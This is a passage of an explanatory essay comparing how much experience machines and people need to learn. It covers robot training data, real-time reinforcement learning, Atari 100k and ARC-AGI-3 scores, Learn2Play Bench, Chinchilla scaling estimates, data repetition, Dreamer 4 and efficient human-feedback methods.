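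Teleoperation gives the most directly usable data, because the robot can make every recorded movement. But Potter notes that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, and he understands that only a fraction of the recordings are useful. The lack of touch and the delay in the controls make operators slow, so a robot that copies them learns slow movements. In *Take Ten-Thousand*, a Beijing researcher told Chen that operators often suffered fatigue and joint pain, and that a set of equipment could cost hundreds of thousands of yuan.

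Wearable cameras are cheap, and people can use them at home or at work without a robot. But a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard she squeezed, and her hand has different joints from a robot's gripper. According to Unidata, most footage also lacks depth and a record of where the camera was, so the scene is hard to reconstruct in three dimensions. NVIDIA's release includes hand and head tracking, which helps developers convert a person's movements into a robot's. The head of one data company told Yang that he could use only about half of the footage his contractors submitted.

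*Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026) reports that NVIDIA varied the share of its human video used in pretraining from none to all, then tried 72 tasks. Success on a physical robot rose from 50% to 70%. The gain is substantial, but it took about 400,000 hours of video. GR00T 2 also learned from 10,184 hours of people using handheld grippers. These offer a compromise, since a person can carry one anywhere and its grip is close to a robot's.

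Working robots record the forces, failures and unusual objects of a real job, and a customer helps pay for the data. But nobody will put a robot to work until it is useful. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Goldberg would solve it with conventional engineering, and companies that collect human video hope to solve it with pretraining. Either way, the first robots at work will mostly record tasks that robots can already do.

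### A world that does not wait

A larger fleet of robots collects more experience, but it doesn't give each robot more time to decide. A conveyor belt keeps moving while a robot chooses an action, whereas most simulations pause until the program has chosen. OpenAI Five could even practise at half speed.

Suppose a robot picks bottles off a belt that moves half a metre a second, and its model takes one second to choose a movement. By the time the arm starts, the bottle is 50 centimetres further along. *Real-time Reinforcement Learning*, from the Quebec research institute Mila, distinguishes two problems here. One is inaction, because the robot does nothing useful while it computes. The other is delay, because its movement is based on an outdated view of the belt. The robot can learn to aim ahead if the belt runs steadily, but it can't anticipate a worker knocking the bottle during that second.

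Mila's researchers have a partial remedy for each problem. To reduce inaction, they run several copies of the model with staggered starts. If each copy takes one second to choose an action, ten copies started a tenth of a second apart will together produce a new action every tenth of a second, but each action will still be based on information that is one second old. In their tests on real-time games, this helped large models keep up, though performance still fell as the models grew.

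A picture normally passes through a network's layers one after another, so 20 layers that take 5 milliseconds each need 100 milliseconds. The remedy for this delay is to change the network so that it computes all its layers at once, each working on information from a different moment, and to add shortcuts that carry the newest picture straight to the output. The network can then react to that picture within 5 milliseconds, but the reaction is based on much less processing.

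GR00T 2 involves the same trade-off between speed and careful planning. Infobae reports that a smaller version makes a prediction in 124 milliseconds, during which the bottle would move about 6 centimetres. When a second, slower model plans the steps, the full model succeeds at assembling toys in at least 97 of 100 attempts, instead of 71 to 84. But in a waste-sorting test with this planner, the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions, long enough for the bottle to travel three and a half metres.

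### Outcomes that take months

*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation, several of which concern time. Often there is no separate version of a physical system to practice on, so the program has to learn from a limited number of attempts on the real one, where its mistakes have real consequences. Rewards may also arrive long after the actions that earned them.

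A program that decides how often to grease a bearing that usually lasts 18 months is like Silver and Sutton's health assistant. It can try many options at once but has to wait for the results, so four rounds would take six years. Engineers can shorten this if an early sign, such as vibration after one month, predicts when the bearing will fail, but somebody must first have watched enough bearings wear out to know that it does.

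Crops add another difficulty, because results that arrive together may have the same cause. A farmer with a thousand wheat fields can test a thousand ways of watering in one season, but if the fields are all in the same region and the summer is wet, the farmer won't learn what to do in a drought. The farmer has to wait for a dry year or find fields in a different climate.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that cells and animals grow at their own speed, and that scientists often have to do experiments in sequence because each depends on the last. A project such as curing a cancer may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

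He also thinks that intelligence can find ways around many delays. Drug trials, for example, are slow partly because many drugs work only slightly better than the alternative, so researchers need many patients to detect the difference. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. A better drug would therefore save much of the time spent recruiting. But if the trial measures whether patients relapse within two years, researchers still have to follow the last patient to join for two years.

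Amodei predicts that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. Even this optimistic forecast implies only a tenfold acceleration, while AlphaZero accumulated chess practice more than four million times faster than a person playing at a board.

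## People and machines on unfamiliar tasks

The first two views imply different results on a task that is new to both people and machines. If people have a better way of learning, they should stay ahead even when their existing knowledge doesn't help. If they learn quickly because of what they learned earlier, they should slow down when researchers hide everything familiar, and a machine that starts with similar knowledge should learn about as fast as they do. Two experiments and three benchmarks offer evidence on this, though none compares people and machines on fully equal terms.

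### A game with its familiar parts hidden

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a small platform game harder to recognise without changing how it works. The player has to climb ladders between platforms, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, fetch a key and reach a door. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than one. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible. Every version in the table has the same layout, rules and shortest route.

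| What the version hid | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What the objects are (plain coloured blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What the objects are, with misleading pictures (spikes look like ice cream) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Where the objects are (plain blocks among decoys) | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Which surfaces hold a player or can be climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
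| All of these visual cues | about 20 | about 40 |

In the original game, it is almost obvious what to do, and nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players reached the key first. Those players could still see that the blocks were worth visiting. Decoys removed this clue as well, and players then needed nearly twice as long as they had with the plain blocks alone.

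In the hardest version, people moved almost at random and visited nine times as many positions as in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The people who quit were probably among the slowest, so the 20-minute completion time may understate the game's difficulty.

Even these players could still rely on knowing that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character to the left. When the researchers turned the original game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, the average time rose to about three minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had a similar effect. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, although they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

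The full game was too difficult for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers compared people with a machine on a smaller game. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty played a version in which everything looked different, and they needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A program with an added reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version. That is about 1,300 times as many as people needed for the original version and about 600 times as many as they needed for the altered one.

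If hiding every cue slowed people elevenfold here too, as it did in the full game, the ratio would still be about 120 to one. This estimate is rough because the two games differ. People's remaining advantage would include both what they know about gravity, arrow keys and games in general and any better way of learning, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

The program had a little prior knowledge of its own. It learned just as fast when the researchers hid what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were solid. But it needed nearly twice as many inputs when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its type of network, which has a built-in tendency to treat similar-looking parts of the screen the same way.

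Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In a very simple game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random ran into hidden rewards and collected almost four times as much reward as the people did.

### A program that expects objects and goals

Researchers can give knowledge to a program instead of taking it away from people. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes EMPA, a program that starts with general ideas about how simple video games work. It assumes that a game contains several kinds of object, and that each kind stays still, moves regularly or randomly, or chases or avoids something. It also assumes that when two objects touch, one may push, destroy or pick up the other, and that the game ends when no objects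 of some kind are left.

EMPA doesn't know in advance which of these rules apply. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, and EMPA narrows them down in a repeating cycle:

1. It compares possible sets of rules with what has happened so far, and favours those that make these events most probable.
2. It looks for kinds of object that it has never seen touch, and plans how to bring them together.
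3. It uses the most probable rules to simulate what its actions would do, and searches for a way to win.

If EMPA loses a game by touching a red block, for example, it infers that red blocks are deadly and avoids the rest of them. Double DQN, a successor to the deep Q-network, typically touched deadly objects hundreds or thousands of times before it learned to avoid them.

The test used 90 games, and 300 people played six each, so 20 people played every game. They knew only which keys they could press. Every object was a plain coloured block, and the colours varied at random from person to person, so nobody could guess that a green block was safe. Tsividis and colleagues measured learning efficiency with a formula that rewards both progress and speed:

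learning efficiency = (levels completed ÷ levels in the game) × (levels completed ÷ steps taken)

In Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Its efficiency was at least 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and never finished the third. Counting only the steps it took to finish those two levels, its efficiency was 0.4 × 2/250,000, or 0.0000032. EMPA's was more than 1,500 times higher.

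EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on roughly two-thirds. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. This is partly because such programs start by acting at random. People usually finished a game within 1,000 actions, a stage at which Double DQN was still choosing its actions randomly.

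The comparison between EMPA and people was not quite equal either. EMPA received a list of objects, their positions and their contacts, while people had to read the screen. The game paused while EMPA chose a move but kept running while a person thought. Most importantly, EMPA describes possible games in the same language that the researchers used to write them, so the correct rules were nearly always among those it could consider. People bring ideas that also have to work outside games, such as in kitchens and on roads. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work in settings that fit EMPA's assumptions less well.

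The researchers also removed parts of EMPA to see which ones it needed. A version that kept the prior knowledge of what kinds of rule to expect, but explored mostly at random, failed on many games. If a player has to fetch a key, open a door and then cross a road before learning anything about the goal, random moves will almost never complete that sequence. Prior knowledge helped because EMPA used it to choose what to try next.

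### Two hours of Atari

The Atari 100k benchmark holds practice time equal instead. A program may take 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games. Each action lasts four frames, so the program gets 400,000 frames per game, or an hour and 51 minutes of play at 60 frames a second. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) gives this as roughly two hours.

Points in different games aren't comparable, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score:

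human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) ÷ (human score − random score)

A program that plays no better than chance gets 0, and one that matches the human score gets 1. The human scores are fixed averages for professional play from the 2015 deep Q-network study, according to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). *DyMoDreamer* (2025) adds that the human players practiced each game under the same limit as the programs. The two therefore had about equal practice on each game, but the human players also had a lifetime of earlier experience, which the programs lacked.

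A score of 1 is also far below the best human scores. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the average human world record at 1,230 times the usual human reference.

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its program has a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The paper's scores for individual games give a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23, but either way, an untrained network can now learn most of these games better in two hours than a professional does.

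The averages conceal some complete failures:

| Game | Random play | Professional | EfficientZero V2 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
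| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

Breakout and Demon Attack account for more than a third of the sum of EfficientZero V2's scores across the 26 games. A program that matched these two scores but played at chance level in the other 24 games would still have a mean of 1.01, slightly above the human level of 1, and a median of zero. If every score above 1 counted as 1, EfficientZero V2's mean would fall to 0.66.

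BBF, an earlier program, shows the same problem. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) gives it a mean of 2.25, although it beats the human score in only 12 games and its median is 0.92. Many researchers now also report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results and is 1.05 for BBF.

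A better average can even hide a decline in a single game. The original EfficientZero scored 21.8 in Freeway, and its successor scores 0. The player gets a point only for crossing the whole road, which random button presses almost never achieve. Private Eye also penalizes aimless play, whereas Breakout gives a point for nearly every brick.

Progress on the averages seems to have slowed since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the best program. *DyMoDreamer* later reached a mean of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, and the program in *NASDAQ* (2026) reached a mean of 0.93 and a median of 0.34. MeanQ-BBF, from *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), improves on BBF in the maze game Amidar but scores 292, compared with 1,720 for a person.

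### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, counts actions instead of hours. François Chollet, who argued that tests of intelligence should control for prior knowledge, helped design it. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what these actions do or how to win. The game waits for each action, so quick reflexes don't help.

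*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games that rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with goals, and that avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and a game qualifies if at least two of them finish all its levels.

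For each level that a program finishes, the score depends on how many actions it needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ program's actions)²

If the human figure is 10 actions, a program that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. A program can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but not on a whole game. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can do any amount of computation between them without lowering its score.

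The human figure comes from a roughly middle performer among those who finished the level, so the people who failed don't affect it. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means some people solved each one. A typical visitor to the test centre could score well below 100%.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would score 4%. So a score of 0.50% means the model left most levels unfinished.

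In September 2026, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% in one test and 99.9% in another. A model could get 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on most levels and failing some of the hardest. To get 99.9%, it has to finish nearly every level about as efficiently as people do.

The two tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can still see of earlier turns. ARC Prize's Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, so ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare them. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context (the material in its input).

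This probably matters so much because a game can last for hundreds of moves. A model that no longer has a record of what a key did on the first level has to test the key again, which uses up actions. People rely on their own memory when they play, which is a reason to let a model use the memory system its developer built. That reason is weaker if developers have tuned the system to this kind of game.

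ARC Prize had already seen a harness that researchers built around a few of the public games raise Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game. On another game, the model scored 0.0% with and without the harness. *VISTA* (2026) and *Schema* (2026) test new harnesses on all 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize doesn't accept public-game results as evidence of general progress, because these games are easier than the private ones and anyone can study them.

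People outside a company also can't be sure how unfamiliar the games are to its model. A developer could generate millions of similar games and train on them. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the two earlier versions of the benchmark. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmark's usual colour names in its reasoning, although the test had given it only numbers.

People may also have been better than models at seeing the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games as short strings of text, as closely as the puzzles allowed. On these text versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than models. The evidence is limited to five approximate copies, but it suggests that part of people's early lead came from a lifetime of looking at shapes.

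### What students and agents do after a failure

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared students with language-model agents over repeated attempts at 20 new text games. The rules often contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps an employee get promoted, but working hard does not. Players see a goal and a list of possible actions, and have to discover the rest from the results of their actions.

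The score counts five attempts at most games and ten at the five hardest. Half the games repeat the same situation on every attempt, while the rest change the characters, objects or layout but keep the same rules. Because their parameters never change, the agents can improve only by using what they have kept from earlier attempts.

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface as the agents. The students could not use AI tools or code, while some agents could write and run programs. On the common scale, 100 is the best possible score for most games and an estimate of the best possible score for the rest. OpenCode and Claude Code are harnesses.

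| Player | Best attempt | Average of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best students scored higher than any agent. But the top row shows the highest score among more than 20 students, chosen separately for each game, while an agent's figure averages the best attempts from three runs. An agent would also score higher if it had 25 runs and only the best one counted. The average student did worse than every agent in the study except GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode.

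The students seem to have made somewhat better use of failure. In the games where the situation stays the same, the top three students in each game followed a drop in score from one attempt to the next with a new personal best in 13 of 39 cases (33%). Agents based on Claude Opus 5 did so in 52 of 238 (22%). The students also changed their actions more between attempts. The similarity between consecutive attempts averaged 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents, where 1 means identical.

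With only 39 human cases, this difference could easily be chance. Choosing the three highest scorers also favours students who set new records, and some of the agents kept no memory between attempts. The average student might recover no better than an agent that remembers its mistakes.

Individual games show more clearly how an agent can draw the wrong lesson from a failure. In GemForge, players combine ingredients into increasingly valuable gems. One agent, which rewrote its own instructions after each attempt, combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. It then instructed itself never to combine gems at that level or the next, including pairs it had not tried. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 three times in a row.

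An agent that keeps the full record of its attempts can see that it tried only one pair. With one model, Kimi K3, keeping the full record gave better results than the more elaborate methods, but it did not with Claude Opus 5.

Students had different weaknesses. In Model Auditor, the player tests an unknown machine and then predicts its outputs. The two students with the highest scores made up to 40 tests in an early attempt, but at most one in each of their last two attempts. An agent wrote a program to find rules that fitted the results, checked whether other rules would fit equally well, and scored 100 twice. The students may have been tired, bored or overconfident, none of which would show that they were worse at learning from the results they had.

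### Learning method and prior knowledge

People start quickly largely because of prior knowledge. They were about eleven times slower when Dubey's team hid what they could recognise, and EMPA came close to human speed once it had suitable knowledge about objects and goals. But a learner also has to look for informative experience. EMPA's knowledge helped little in many games when it explored at random, and the GemForge agent stopped improving because it ruled out the experiments it needed.

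Atari games provide the best evidence about learning methods, because the deep Q-network and EfficientZero V2 both start with no information about a game. EfficientZero V2, the newer program, needs much less play. That difference must come from how the two programs learn, since neither had evolution or a childhood to prepare it.

Models with broad earlier training can now solve some new puzzles in about as few actions as people. As with AdA, this doesn't show that they needed as little earlier experience as people did.

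So people may still learn better from less experience. A more direct test would be to train a model on about as much experience as a child has and then give it ARC-AGI-3. The BabyLM results suggest that a model trained on text alone would do badly because it couldn't reliably learn in context.

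## Whether computation can replace experience

A company can rent more computers within days, but it can't buy another internet's worth of text or collect a thousand years of robot data that quickly. Developers have therefore tried to use more computation to help machines learn more from each real example. They have tried larger models, repeated passes over the same data, practice using a model's own predictions, and more careful use of each judgement or attempt they collect.

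### What a larger model saves

Larger language models need less text to reach a given level of performance. The usual estimate of how much less comes from a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and which takes its name from their model Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict every word a writer will choose. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from its limited data. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

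Training takes an amount of computation roughly proportional to N × D. A model is compute-optimal if no other combination of size and data would give a lower loss for the same computation. Making it 1% larger and giving it 1% less text would then bring no benefit, because the gain from size would cancel the loss from having less data. This happens when

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is then b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. In an infinitely large model, the size term disappears. If that model reaches the same loss with a smaller number of tokens, D′, then

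B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b)

The Chinchilla team's exponents, a = 0.339 and b = 0.285, give a saving of 8.5 times. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the team's data from a published chart and found that the original fit was wrong because the fitting software had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, give a saving of 7.1 times.

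In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel estimates the saving at about tenfold and concludes that size cannot explain why people need so much less data than models. If a compute-optimal model needs 10 trillion tokens, an infinitely large one would still need 1.4 trillion by the corrected formula, which is 7,000 times his estimate of what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

He adds that different constants would not change the nature of this result. The saving is always finite, but it rises steeply as the exponents fall. If both were 0.1, the saving would be a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The exponents researchers have measured are well above 0.1.

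The saving also depends on the model used for comparison. Companies often train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, because small models cost less to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives 2,000 tokens per parameter as current practice for such models, compared with 20 for a compute-optimal one. At 2,000 tokens per parameter, limited size causes most of the avoidable loss, and by the corrected formula an infinitely large model would need only about 1/160 as much text to reach the same loss. But this matters less for the largest models. If a model has 5 trillion parameters, as Patel estimates, training it on 100 trillion tokens would give the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

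### A model the size of a brain

Knoche thinks the brain's size partly explains how efficiently it learns. A human brain has about 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. If each were equivalent to one parameter, the brain would be 30 times as large as Patel's 5-trillion-parameter model. Knoche argues that brains could evolve more synapses by using more energy, but a lifespan limits how much anyone can experience. Evolution therefore favoured very large brains that learn from little data, which would be a wasteful choice for a company trying to save computation.

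The Chinchilla formula may be a poor guide to such a lopsided learner. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it makes its largest errors when a model is very big or very small for its data, because it treats size and data as independent. In their measurements, increasing both lowered the loss more than the separate effects would suggest. They allow for this by raising the sum of the two terms to a power k:

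L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

On their own training runs, this reduced the average error from 5.2% to 0.7% for models well beyond the fitted range. The same derivation still gives the saving from a larger model, with only the exponents changed, because k applies equally to both models. The table shows how much less text a larger model would need than a compute-optimal one. Farseer is a published collection of training runs.

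| Formula and data | a | b | Saving, 30 times larger | Saving, infinitely large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla, corrected fit | 0.348 | 0.366 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.32 | 0.39 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

A brain-sized model would thus need between 2.5 and 5 times less data, far short of the factor of thousands that Patel wants to explain. But these formulas are a poor guide to a learner with as few words per connection as a person. Besiroglu and colleagues left five Chinchilla runs out of their main fit, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other runs with similar computation. The formula already predicts badly at those ratios, and a person's ratio is far lower: someone who has heard and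 read 200 million words has one word for every 750,000 synapses.

Less extreme forecasts can also be unreliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the Chinchilla formula that fit them at least as well as the standard one. For much larger models, these versions' estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146.

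A synapse may also be a poor match for a parameter. Knoche cites a study that needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of one brain cell, which suggests that counting synapses understates the brain's capacity. Byrnes replies that much of a cell's complexity may do nothing useful. Similarly, engineers need 22 parameters to describe a transistor's physics, but a transistor in a computer only has to switch on and off.

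Byrnes agrees that the brain could in principle be a gigantic language model that learns efficiently because of its size. He doubts it because the brain keeps learning throughout life and its circuits look nothing like a language model's layers. If he is right, the brain has its own formula with its own constants, and we cannot find it by extending the Chinchilla curve.

### Going over the same data again

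Training a model on the same text several times is the simplest way to spend more computation on it. Knoche reports that up to four passes can lower the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much new text. Further passes help less, and eventually the model overfits, memorising its training text instead of learning patterns that apply to other text.

Kim and colleagues tested how much computation can help when data is fixed. They trained their models on 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's estimate of a person's total. With ordinary settings, repeating the text too often made the models worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, even after the team adjusted the number of passes over the text for each.

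The team avoided this by increasing weight decay, a setting that keeps pulling parameters towards zero and so makes memorising harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. Loss then kept falling as models grew, even with seven parameters for every token. The best single model did as well as the ordinary method would have with 2.09 times as much text.

Training several models separately and averaging their predictions worked better still. Each model sees the text in a different order and starts from different random parameters, so it may pick up patterns that the others miss. Averaging five models of 1.4 billion parameters each was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much text. The team extrapolated to infinitely many models of infinite size and estimated a limit of 5.17 times as much text.

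At that limit, 200 million tokens would be worth about a billion, still short of the 2.5 to 5 billion that in-context learning seems to require. Kim and colleagues tested their models on questions about basic science and the everyday physical world, but not on in-context learning.

The researchers' largest reported data saving, 17.5 times, is for a pretrained model that they trained further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models, combined by averaging, scored 40.6% across three tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the full-data model used settings from an earlier project. Better settings and repeated passes over the data raised the score of a single model trained on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%. The same changes might have improved the full-data model too, so 17.5 probably overstates the saving.

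Running eight models takes eight times as much computation as running one. To avoid this, the team had eight small models generate text and trained a single small model on a mixture of that text and the original. The single model kept 83% of the benefit of using all eight. When only one model generated the text, a new model of the same size trained on the mixture still performed better than the first.

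Knoche describes a related method called synthetic bootstrapped pretraining. It finds pairs of similar documents in a collection, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to write new documents for the collection. Training on the enlarged collection gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. Rewriting a document from another angle may teach a model to distinguish the underlying idea from the wording.

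### How Dreamer 4 practises

A program that acts can go further and predict the results of actions it has never taken. Dreamer 4, a 2025 program by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, learned to play the building game Minecraft this way. Its world model is a large network that predicts video of the game. According to Knoche's account, training works as follows:

1. The world model studies 2,500 hours of recorded human play, with the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learns to predict what will appear on the screen after each action.
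2. Event labels in the recordings provide rewards for the tasks that the program has to learn.
3. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the policy chooses again. This continues until they have produced an imagined rollout.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the actions that led to rewards in the imagined rollouts more likely, and the policy practises again.

Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of actions in sequence. The program was the first to do it from recordings alone, without playing the real game during training. The recordings amount to 104 days of continuous play. The program also clearly outperformed earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data, equivalent to about 29 years of play. Neither duration includes imagined play.

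Dreamer 4's world model predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when the players' actions were labelled for only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video as when they were labelled for all of them. That is encouraging for robot developers, who have far more video of people than recordings of motor commands, though they would still have to translate human hand movements into gripper movements.

Dreamer 4 also learned from recordings of people who already knew how to play. Its predecessor, DreamerV3, found diamonds without any human examples, but it had to practise in the real game. A world model's accuracy is limited by the experience it was trained on. If no player in the recordings ever poured water onto lava, the model has to extrapolate what happens, and the policy may learn to rely on a wrong prediction.

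Waymo and Tesla also use learned world models. According to Knoche, Waymo trains its software on billions of miles simulated by such a model. Both companies still collect enormous amounts of real driving data, so their simulated practice has supplemented real experience without replacing it.

### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of comparisons with people. In an argument he first made in 2021, he imagines a version of AlphaZero that learns the rules of chess from only 100 real games and simulates its other 39,999,900 games internally. He would find that interesting, but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns.

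At an hour a game, 100 games would take a person 100 hours, less than a hundredth of the 11,000 hours that players need on average to reach master level. Forty million games would take more than 3,600 times those 11,000 hours. So the same program looks far more efficient than a person if we count 100 games, and far less efficient if we count 40 million.

People also practise in their heads, but this takes time they could spend on something else. A woman who replays yesterday's chess game on the bus isn't paying much attention to the street. Her waking hours therefore already include her imagined practice, whereas a program's imagined games are in addition to its real ones.

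A reader of the exchange suggested that people might run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible, but Knoche thinks the brain probably does learn from imagined events. He points to hippocampal replay, in which brain cells repeat patterns of activity from earlier experience. Neither estimates how much practice this adds.

Whether to count only real experience or simulated experience as well depends on the question. If a robot breaks a glass whenever it makes a mistake, developers should count real attempts, because only those break glasses. Someone comparing how much a program and a person learn from each game should count all the program's games, including simulated ones. EfficientZero V2's two hours of Atari play are a fair measure of how much real experience it needed, but they leave out the moves it simulated and the old frames it analysed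 again. Its scores therefore show that computation can replace a great deal of real play, but are weaker evidence that the program learns as people do.

### Asking more informative questions

Developers also use human judgements to train language models. In the usual method, a model writes two answers to a prompt and a person picks the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. Every choice takes a person's time, so developers want to learn as much as possible from each one.

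Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared two ways of doing this. The standard approach collects all the choices first, using answers from the original model. Their method updates both networks after every 64 prompts, so later choices are between better answers. It also writes 16 answers to each prompt and has 100 small networks predict which of any two a person would prefer. It then asks a person to choose between the two answers on which the predictions vary most.

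For example, one prompt requires the model to classify a comment about water-rich vegetables as positive or negative. The model would learn almost nothing from a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but it can learn how to classify the comment from a choice between "positive" and "Neutral."

The new method needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the standard method with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold reduction, with one million choices matching a billion. They made this prediction by extending fitted curves, and a billion choices is 5,000 times as many as the standard method received in the experiment.

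However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, simulated these human choices and also judged the finished models. It had learned from real human choices, but thousands of people may disagree in ways that one simulator does not reproduce. The experiment also does not separately measure the extra computation, though writing 16 answers clearly takes more computation than writing two.

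### Learning more from each attempt

The improvement that a language model gets from a record of its failed attempts lasts only while the record is in its input. Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, tried to make the improvement permanent without any further attempts. Their method, experience distillation, uses two copies of the same model:

1. The model attempts a task several times, and each new attempt can draw on the record of earlier ones.
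2. One copy, the teacher, reads the record. At each point in the old attempts, it decides what it would do now that it knows how they turned out.
3. The other copy, the student, sees the same points without the full record, and trains to make the teacher's decisions.

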